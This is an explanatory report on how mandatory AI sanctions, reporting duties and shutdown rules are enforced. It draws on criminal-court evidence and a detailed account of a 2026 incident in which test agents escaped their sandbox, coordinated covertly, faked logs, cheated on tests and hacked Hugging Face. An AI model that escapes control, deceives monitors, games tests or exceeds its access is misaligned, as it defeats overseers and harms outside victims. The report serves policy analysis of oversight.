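# Enforcement of mandatory sanctions and shutdown rules after AI incidents

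## What a mandatory sanction is and the steps it must pass through

A mandatory sanction is a penalty, a shutdown or a duty to pay damages that a rule requires once a stated event has occurred. Legislatures used such sanctions long before anyone regulated AI, such as minimum prison terms for certain crimes, closure orders for dangerous mines, and automatic spending cuts when a government misses a budget target. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since written rules on what should follow when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. The companies that build the most capable systems have also published their own rules, called safety frameworks, which set out the findings that require safeguards, a pause or a halt.

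The trigger is the event or measurement that requires the sanction. The enforcer is whoever must decide whether the trigger has occurred and, if it has, apply the sanction. This may be a prosecutor, a judge, a regulator or, under a safety framework, an employee of the company itself. Enforcers sometimes avoid making that decision or applying the sanction, and any step they take to do so, lawful or not, is a bypass. In charge bargaining, for example, a prosecutor replaces a charge that carries a mandatory sentence with one that does not, usually in return for a guilty plea. Regulators may use forbearance, which means choosing to delay or withhold an action that the rules require.

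### "Shall" and "may"

Whether a statutory sanction is mandatory or discretionary often depends on one verb. "Shall" requires the enforcer to act, while "may" lets the enforcer choose. The EU's AI Act uses both. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, when the provider of a high-risk AI system reports a serious incident, the national authority that polices the market "shall take appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report. For providers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, the European Commission's *Article 101* provides that the Commission "may impose" fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore find an infringement and impose no fine without breaching that article.

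A rule that uses "shall" can still leave the authority considerable discretion. The authority must act within seven days, but it decides what is "appropriate". Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, a law firm's briefing for companies, lists product recalls among the measures that authorities "may" order within the seven days.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, has a different gap. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, which the law defines by the computing power they use, and its heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework "shall be subject to a civil penalty" of up to $1 million per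 violation. The state can collect the money only if the Attorney General sues, and the penalty section does not require him to. The word "shall" exposes the developer to a penalty but places no duty on the enforcer, so judging whether a sanction is mandatory requires checking who is under the duty.

AI developers face three kinds of sanction, and each depends on different people. A penalty is a punishment, usually a sum of money paid to the state, and a regulator or prosecutor has to pursue it. A shutdown order is a binding instruction to stop training, running or offering an AI model. Someone with control over the machines has to comply with it, and the developer and its customers bear losses from the first day. Liability is a duty to compensate the people harmed, who normally have to bring the claim themselves. Under strict liability, they do not have to prove that the developer was careless.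 Delay matters more for shutdown orders than for fines, because the harm may already be done if an order comes even two weeks late, while a fine can still be collected after two years.

### Why legislators take the choice away

One reason to make a sanction mandatory is deterrence, because a developer that is certain to be punished for a breach has more reason to avoid it than one that expects to negotiate. Another is equal treatment, since an enforcer without a choice cannot go easier on a company with better lawyers or connections. A third is what has become known as the commitment problem, which the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out in their 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it wants people to believe that it will never pay for flood defences there. Once the houses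 are built, though, defending them is the sensible policy. Builders foresee this and build. The government makes the best choice open to it at each moment and still ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. A regulator could face the same problem with an AI incident. Beforehand, it wants developers to believe that a dangerous model will be taken offline. Afterwards, the damage is done, hospitals and businesses may depend on the model, and switching it off would cause further harm. A mandatory rule is an attempt to make that later decision in advance, but it also applies in cases nobody foresaw, including some where relenting would be right.

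### Six steps from incident to sanction

Writing "shall" into a law removes the choice at one point in a longer process. Between an incident and a sanction, six things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the incident. This may be the victim, the developer's own monitoring staff or an outsider.
2. News of it reaches the enforcer. SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, the law's term for the events it makes reportable. The report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while the power to sue sits with the Attorney General.
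3. The enforcer classes the event as one that meets the trigger.
4. The enforcer orders the sanction.
5. The order survives any request for a waiver and any appeal.
6. Someone carries the order out: the developer pays the fine or the damages, or actually takes the model offline.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step works 80% of the time. Of 100 incidents that ought to lead to a sanction, people notice 80. Of those, 64 reach the enforcer, who classes 51 as meeting the trigger and orders a sanction in 41. About 33 orders survive waiver and appeal, and 26 take effect. The general formula is a product,

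P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆,

and 0.8⁶ is about 0.26. The rule fails in roughly three cases out of four, although the people responsible for any single step see four cases in five go through. At 90% per step the result is still only 53%. For the rule to catch nine incidents in ten, every step has to work about 98% of the time.

This weakens deterrence, because a developer that thinks ahead will weigh the sanction by its probability. A 26% chance of paying a $1 million fine has an expected cost of about $260,000. A company that considered only the money would therefore not spend $400,000 on a precaution that it would buy if the fine were certain.

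Because the rates multiply, the weakest step deserves the most attention. If five steps each work 95% of the time and a sixth works 30% of the time, the total is 23%, slightly worse than the 26% from six steps at 80%. Doubling the weak step's rate to 60% doubles the total, while perfecting one of the strong steps adds little more than one percentage point. A legislature therefore gains very little by tightening the wording of the order when the problem is that nobody reports incidents.

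The calculation is exact as long as each rate counts only the cases that passed the previous step. But it doesn't show that the steps are linked in practice. Some incidents are scandals, and a scandal tends to pass every step. Suppose half of all incidents are so public that they always pass every step, while the other half are quiet and have a 60% chance at each. The average chance at each step, taken over all incidents, is still 80%, but the overall rate rises from 26% to 52%. Nearly all of that 52% comes from the scandals; fewer than 5% of the quiet incidents end in a sanction. An enforcement record based on famous cases would therefore make such a rule look far more reliable than it is.

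A later step can also make earlier steps less likely to succeed. An engineer who knows that a report will automatically lead to a shutdown has a reason not to write it. An official who thinks the prescribed penalty is too harsh can decide that the event does not quite fit the law's description. Making the order automatic may therefore reduce the share of incidents that pass the earlier steps, and a drafter cannot assume that those steps will be unaffected.

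### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how these steps work in practice. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The models worked as agents, carrying out long sequences of actions on a computer without a person directing each one. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the open internet, but they got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private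 code repositories.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best outside account of what the agents did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had test tasks that were impossible because the test was faulty, and they looked for a way to cheat.

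It is less clear than the first reports suggested what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models trying to take the test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter summary published alongside the technical report, adds that the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

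Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself in the week of 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system and said it had informed law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July an OpenAI security alert detected suspicious activity inside the company's own network, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials in its own clean-up. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended and five days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

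By then OpenAI had passed over several signals, all described in its own technical report. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the same cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal system with administrator rights. OpenAI took that system offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The people leading the response at that point did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

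Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI said more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Both descriptions fit the dates. The advice of 27 June matters most for anyone drafting a rule, because staff had noticed the problem and traced it to its source but were still free to decide that the run could continue. A mandatory halt would have removed that freedom only if its trigger had covered what they saw that day, which was unauthorised activity inside the company and not yet an attack on anyone else.

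The evidence on who knew what, and when, is weaker than the evidence on what the agents did. METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied and relied heavily on AI tools to read it, but it examined more than a thousand transcripts and reached its own conclusions. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's detection of the incident and its response, and the period under study began on 26 June, a month after the first sighting. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI for evidence of what the company knew, and even OpenAI's account is in dispute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asserts that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it.

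The dates would matter a great deal under a law like SB 53, whose 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. If the period had started with the sighting in late May, it would have ended before the attack began. If it had started on 20 July, it would have ended on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. The start date did not matter in this case because the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, a state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI itself decided to stop work on the research model. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the state's lawsuit relied on claims of unfair competition and public nuisance. Under SB 53's reporting rule, the process ended at the third step because officials did not class the incident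 as one that developers must report, although people had noticed it and the state knew about it.

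## Deciding whether an event triggers the rule

Under the frontier AI laws enacted so far, a developer must report an incident but usually doesn't have to do anything more. The fines in these laws are for failing to report, not for the incident itself. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act goes a little further, because the national authority must take some measure after receiving a report. A legislature that later adds a mandatory penalty or shutdown will probably tie it to incident definitions like the ones in these laws, so it is worth examining how those definitions fared in their first test.

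### Triggers and deadlines

Three American state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, are triggered by a "critical safety incident", which they define identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The EU has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with the rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

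| Law | Trigger | What must or may follow | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. State must review the report. Attorney General may sue over a failure to report. | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same definition as California | Developer must report within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. State must review the report. Attorney General may sue over a failure to report. | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
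| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition as California | Developer must report. | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Provider must report within 15 days, 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure. Authority must take "appropriate measures" within 7 days. | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
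| EU Code of Practice (general-purpose models) | Serious incident involving the model | Signatory must report infrastructure disruption within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. Commission may fine breaches of the Act. | Enforceable since August 2026 |

In California, a frontier developer "shall report any critical safety incident", according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack, a legal database. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports ("shall review"), but reviewing reports from members of the public is optional ("may review"). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes the same distinction. A member of the public who reports an incident in either state therefore depends on an official choosing to review the report. Under the New York act, the Attorney General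 "may bring a civil action" against a large developer that fails to report.

Both statutes require every frontier developer to report incidents, but the fines in their penalty sections apply only to developers with large revenues. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and conceals an incident would break the law without risking those fines.

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to postpone the deadline by delaying its determination.

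*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for laboratory staff, gives New York's starting date and the deadlines in the EU Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The first major amendment to the AI Act came into force in the summer of 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2026), and the rules for high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Article 73 will matter mainly from those dates.

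### The Hugging Face incident, clause by clause

The shared definition has four clauses, and an event has to satisfy only one of them. Three of the four require actual harm.

The clause on stolen models covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face downloaded private code, but nobody was hurt, so this clause does not apply. The clause on loss of control has the same requirement, so it does not apply either, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, at least in the everyday sense.

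The catastrophe clause covers harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The agents did both, but the damage was far below the required scale.

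The remaining clause, on deception, is the only one that requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that gets round its developer's controls or monitoring by using "deceptive techniques" on the developer. The deception must occur "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law, concluded in July that the incident might satisfy each of these elements, but that it was far from clear whether it satisfied them all.

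They were unsure about deception because public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's August investigation supplied much of the missing evidence. According to Mission Local's account, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log that the developer relies on seems clearly to count as a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring.

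Readers of the law disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, as do Kodama and Chen: it covers only tests designed to bring out deception, whereas OpenAI was testing the ability to hack. The narrower reading fits the words "this behavior" better. A developer's lawyer could still answer that breaking out of a test environment is a form of hacking, and that OpenAI had set up the test to elicit hacking. (The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has its own exclusion for structured testing.)

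Catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish. Arnold and Llerena stress that a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries is far from mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. But the law lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and in this incident some 700 agents did both. By the end of August there was a reasonable case that the incident was reportable, although a court could have ruled either way.

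California's officials had decided before then that the hack fell below the reporting threshold. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said so at the hearing on 10 August. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) shows that he named no clause. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as she understood them: the computing and spending thresholds, plus 50 deaths or injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Snow did not correct her, though the deception clause requires no deaths or damage. The committee's briefing paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), had also left out that clause. A month later, a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident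 involving an AI company reportable".

That is a fair description of the law's purpose, but it doesn't settle whether this incident met the definition. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published the evidence about the agents' conduct. Arnold and Llerena point out that a report is meant to give the state the facts, yet the state needs many of those facts to establish that the developer had to file one.

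State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, replied that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 offered "multiple state pathways" to trigger its provisions. The bill's text partly supports him, since it would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's autonomous behaviour, not requested by a user, demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Officials would still have had to judge whether the risk had increased, which is also in dispute under SB 53. Wiener was running for Congress at the time, and he had told KQED in July that he considered SB 53 strong.

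On 21 August, OpenAI also called for an amendment to California's AI law that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI described these as a model behaving in ways that could defeat an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that no other major AI laboratory had called for changes to the law.

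The proposed wording closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. It is a weaker fit for what OpenAI's staff saw in late May and on 27 June, when the agents' known misconduct was still confined to the company. The request also concerns a duty to watch for incidents, and a developer can do that without telling the state what it finds.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports another objection from Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems. Kimura expects the extra staff and monitoring to cost smaller developers relatively more, which would protect OpenAI from competition, though he added that the safeguards might be needed anyway. OpenAI made much the same argument about compliance costs in 2025, when it was lobbying for fewer state requirements.

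### Harm, events and measurements

A drafter can tie a trigger to harm, such as deaths or financial losses, or to an event that may or may not hurt anyone, such as loss of control or the theft of model weights. A trigger can also use a measurement, such as the computing power used in training, a company's revenue or a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, which allows the rule to apply before anything has gone wrong.

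A harm trigger is the easiest to defend in court, because everyone can agree that a person has died even if they dispute the cause. False alarms are rare, which matters when the consequence is as severe as a shutdown. But the trigger applies only after the damage is done, and it depends partly on luck. When the same model escapes in the same way, one victim may lose a week's work while another has to close a hospital. The state also learns little from the trigger, since, as Arnold and Llerena observe, a government will hardly need a report to learn of an incident with 50 deaths.

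Dollar thresholds also raise disputes over which losses count. New York's law excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares, which could be the largest loss for a publicly traded victim.

Event triggers act earlier, but their terms are vaguer. "Loss of control" could describe one agent ignoring an instruction or a thousand agents attacking another company. People may disagree about whether an event counts as "deception" because they disagree about whether a machine intends anything. A few months before the break-in, METR had reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a broad definition may trigger the rule every day. A narrow definition recreates California's problem, in which officials must prove several contested points before they can demand the facts.

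The EU Code has a less demanding trigger, a "serious cybersecurity breach", which requires neither injury nor deception. The Hugging Face break-in looks like one. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that the company has not yet put on the market. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, so OpenAI's duty to report would depend on the smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released.

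Triggers based on measurements look more exact. The American state laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train, counting later fine-tuning, and a developer can calculate that figure in advance. But computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. Kyla Guru, a cyber policy manager at Anthropic, told the California hearing that one of the models in her company's own break-ins was not a frontier model, and she asked whether the threshold should be lowered. A test score measures danger more directly, but the developer usually runs the test. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty arises only when a company assesses a risk, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by doing it badly or not at all.

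One proposal is to make the trigger narrower as the burden on the developer grows. A short report is a small burden, so the law can require one after any unexpected event that reveals a safety failure or a new dangerous ability. Heavier duties would keep the narrow definitions. By the same reasoning, a mandatory shutdown needs a much narrower trigger than a report does, and a legislature that uses one definition for both will probably set the wrong trigger for one of them.

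### How incidents became known in 2026

None of the summer's publicly known incidents came to light through a legally required report. Snow told the hearing that the companies' disclosures were voluntary. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything, Snow described cooperation with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not mention any filings.

Hugging Face discovered the July break-in to its own systems, and OpenAI then recognised that its own models were involved. That disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 logs of its own tests. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Guru explained that an outside evaluator had left an internet connection open, although the test instructions told the model it had none. The organisations had names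 similar to those of the test's fictional targets. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, about three months after the earliest case, and might not have searched its logs if Hugging Face had not detected the break-in.

Meta disclosed break-ins of its own. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which agents had taken over a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed it, so the public learned of it from journalists about four months after it happened.

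The longest known delay, five months from the first event to disclosure, was in an incident involving the US government. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Aydogan (2026) writes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the department processed none of them and that nobody found its systems compromised. OpenAI's proposed amendment would probably not have covered this incident, because filling in a public form does not bypass a security control.

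These cases can't show how common such incidents are. In late July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers had disclosed no escapes, which could mean that they had none, hadn't looked for any or hadn't reported what they found. Each company was still deciding for itself whether to look for escapes and what to disclose.

### The White House demand of 9 October

The federal government responded to the visa applications within a day. President Trump had created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. On 9 October the task force gave Axios a statement requiring AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. Aydogan, summarising the Axios report, writes that the task force called this a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. The statement included no enforcement mechanism or penalty.

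Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. Its legal basis is uncertain because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and a federal body normally needs a statute to punish a private company for staying silent.

Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, soon made the demand look less settled. MeriTalk (2026) reports that on 17 October he presented the visa case as a reason why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that the duty did not yet exist. Clayton also said that the policy built on the accord that AI companies had signed at the White House in September, which is voluntary. The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations.

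The White House demand imposes a duty on developers but does not give an enforcer even the discretion to act if they breach it. Companies could still have reasons to comply, since the government buys their products and can put pressure on them in other ways. Clayton said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and fix the problem, and Anthropic told the task force that the activity had stopped. But it is not yet clear what consequences, if any, a company would face under the demand for concealing an incident.

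### The reporting dilemma

A heavier sanction for an incident gives the developer more reason to hide it. Often only the developer knows at first that anything has happened, so a severe rule can cut off the information needed to enforce it.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Let S be what the sanction costs the developer, d the chance that the enforcer finds out anyway, and F an extra penalty for concealment. A developer that reports pays S. One that hides the incident pays S + F, but only with probability d. If money is all that matters to it, reporting is cheaper when

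F > S × (1 − d) / d.

If the enforcer would discover one hidden incident in five, the penalty for concealment has to be more than four times the sanction for the incident to induce reporting. For a shutdown that costs the developer $50 million, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. California's maximum penalty for a failure to report is $1 million, which under these assumptions would induce reporting only where the sanction cost less than $250,000. If the enforcer discovered half of all hidden incidents, a concealment penalty just above the sanction would be enough, so better detection can greatly reduce the penalty needed.

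The calculation leaves out reasons to report honestly, such as the damage to a company's reputation if a cover-up fails and the chance that employees will talk, especially where the law protects whistleblowers. It also assumes that every report leads to the sanction. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents that no state had required them to report, but they faced no mandatory shutdown or fine, so their disclosures are weak evidence of what they would do under a harsher rule. Disclosure still carried risks. California sued OpenAI over the hacking, and Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than those that do not.

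Punishment can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it chose to search its logs. If each discovery had meant an automatic halt, its managers would have had a reason not to search, and under California's wording no deadline starts until the developer discovers something. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. A drafter who attaches heavy sanctions to the same reports risks losing that evidence.

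Aviation has faced this problem for decades. A 2025 report on frontier AI by California's expert advisers suggested a public registry of AI incidents similar to those used for aircraft and medicines, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel.

The best-known American model, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports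 in 1976.

Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it, avoids a fine or suspension. The FAA may still record the violation if it finds out from another source. This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned. Its reporting system has collected more than two million reports.

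Immunity encourages developers to report incidents by reducing the sanction for those who do, rather than by increasing the sanction for those who hide them. If a developer has a one-in-five chance of being discovered and faces no extra penalty for concealment, it gains by reporting once the sanction for those who report falls below a fifth of the full amount.

In the Hugging Face case, a similar rule could have protected an OpenAI employee or team that reported the forbidden internet access in late May or the alarm of 27 June. It would not have protected the company from the consequences of the July attack, which had a victim and so was more like an accident than a near miss. The 10-day limit would have forced Anthropic to show when it first learned of the visa applications.

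Aviation's reporting system is an imperfect model for AI incidents. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because tens of thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, but a description of a frontier model's escape would identify its developer to anyone in the industry. Frontier developers are also companies, and the FAA deals with airlines through a separate voluntary disclosure programme, in which it drops the fine only if the airline also stops the violation and fixes its cause.

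The state AI laws include little of this arrangement. California keeps incident reports out of public records, but its reporting section does not protect developers from the state using their own reports against them. New York's law requires the office that receives reports to consider passing them to the Attorney General, the official who can sue.

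## Imposing the sentence the law requires: evidence from criminal courts

A mandatory sanction depends on officials who may not want to apply it, even when an incident has been reported to the enforcer and clearly meets the conditions for the sanction. Criminal courts have the longest record of how officials behave in this situation, because legislatures have for centuries passed laws that set a fixed or minimum punishment for particular crimes.

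Michael Tonry's *The Mostly Unintended Effects of Mandatory Penalties* (2009) is the best-known survey of this evidence. It reviews two centuries of research on how courts apply mandatory penalties and whether those penalties deter crime. Tonry, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds "massive evidence" that mandatory minimum sentences lead judges, juries and prosecutors to circumvent them, and no credible evidence that they deter much crime. He also finds that they make officials less accountable and cause similar cases to end very differently. Tonry openly argues that legislatures should repeal these laws, so the underlying studies are a useful check on his conclusion. They found circumvention in almost every setting they covered, but its extent varied widely.

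### New York's drug laws

In 1973, New York set long mandatory prison terms for many drug crimes and restricted plea bargaining. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York helped run an evaluation, published in 1977, that compared what happened to people arrested for drug felonies before and after the change.

| Step | 1972 | First half of 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests that led to an indictment | 39.1% | 25.4% |
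| Indictments that led to a conviction | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| Convictions that led to prison or jail | 33.8% | 54.8% |
| Arrests that led to prison or jail (the product) | 11.5% | 11.0% |

Judges sent a much larger share of convicted defendants to prison or jail, as the legislature had wanted. But a smaller share of arrests led to indictment, and a smaller share of indictments led to conviction, so the chance that an arrest would end in prison or jail barely changed. The law would have looked successful in a study that included only convicted defendants.

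The figures don't prove that officials dropped cases on purpose, because the police may have brought weaker cases and defendants had more reason to fight the charges. Trials rose from about 6% of cases to 16%, and in New York City the time needed to finish a case roughly doubled.

### Bypass before trial

Police can avoid a mandatory sentence at the earliest stage by not making an arrest. In 1975 Massachusetts introduced the Bartley-Fox law, which required a year in prison for anyone convicted of carrying a gun without a licence. Rossman and colleagues at Boston University (1979) found that Boston police became more selective about whom they searched, and that seizures of guns without an arrest more than doubled. This kind of avoidance appears as a gap between seizures and arrests, but only if the police record the seizures.

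The share of defendants who avoided conviction in court also rose, from 53.5% in 1974 to 80% in 1976, but the share of convicted defendants who went to prison rose from 23% to 100%. Together, these figures imply that the law still nearly doubled a defendant's chance of prison, from about 11% to 20%.

Prosecutors can avoid a mandatory sentence by not bringing the charge that carries it. From January 1977, a Michigan law added two years in prison to the sentence of anyone who had a gun while committing a felony, and judges could not suspend the term. Prosecutors could still drop the gun charge, but the chief prosecutor of Wayne County, which includes Detroit, told his roughly 110 assistants to bring it wherever the facts allowed and never to bargain it away.

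*Mandatory Sentencing and the Abolition of Plea Bargaining* (Heumann and Loftin, 1979) compared gun robberies and assaults committed before the law took effect with those committed and decided in its first six months. It also drew on interviews with 23 judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. The assistant prosecutors largely obeyed the policy. A defendant or accomplice had a gun in 242 of the new cases, and prosecutors brought the gun charge in 228 (94%). Doubtful evidence explained most of the other 14. In four, the assistant prosecutors seem to have made an exception that the policy did not allow. One involved a petrol station attendant who had aimed a shotgun at a driver he accused of not paying for $5 of fuel.

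The sample missed anyone whom prosecutors had declined to charge with a felony. Most interviewees thought prosecutors rarely did this, but one prosecutor admitted that in sympathetic cases he would "search like hell to find a legal impediment" to the gun charge.

Charge bargaining usually comes later, once the defendant has been charged and can offer a guilty plea in exchange for a lesser charge. In case data, convictions for the offence that carries the minimum fall while convictions for similar, lesser offences rise. Merritt, Fain and Turner (2006) found this pattern in Oregon after voters approved Measure 11 in 1994, which set long minimum terms for serious violent and sexual crimes. More defendants were convicted of lesser offences outside the measure, while those convicted of the listed crimes received longer sentences than before.

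Supervising prosecutors in Detroit prevented most charge bargaining by watching for it. They tracked gun cases by computer, required assistant prosecutors to file a form whenever a judge dismissed a gun charge, and appealed where they could. One experienced assistant, who was in line for promotion, did not object when a judge reduced a felony charge and dismissed the gun charge. His supervisors ordered a transcript, concluded that he and the judge had probably arranged it in private, and thought less of him.

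### Bypass in the courtroom

Defence lawyers who could no longer bargain with Detroit's prosecutors turned to the judges. A defendant can give up the right to a jury and ask for a bench trial, in which a judge alone decides the facts. If the judge convicted the defendant of a misdemeanour, a less serious crime, the defendant escaped the gun charge because the law applied only to felonies. The prosecution could not easily appeal. Some lawyers agreed the result with the judge beforehand, and others relied on what they knew of the judge's views.

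Heumann and Loftin traced 39 cases of felonious assault, a charge that often grew out of quarrels between relatives or acquaintances, in which prosecutors had brought the gun charge. Fourteen were dismissed. In eight more, the felony was reduced to a misdemeanour or the gun charge was dropped before trial. Six defendants chose jury trials, and juries acquitted five and convicted one of a misdemeanour. Another six chose bench trials, and judges acquitted one and convicted five of misdemeanours. Only five of the 39 cases ended in the mandatory two-year sentence, all after guilty pleas.

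Many of the other 34 cases collapsed because a witness failed to appear or the victim no longer wanted to continue, not because officials bypassed the law. Dismissals and acquittals had already ended 55% of such cases before the law, compared with 51% afterwards. The trials are better evidence that officials bypassed the law. Among the felonious assault cases that got past the early hearings, the share that went to trial rose from 16% to 41%, and none of those trials produced the mandatory sentence.

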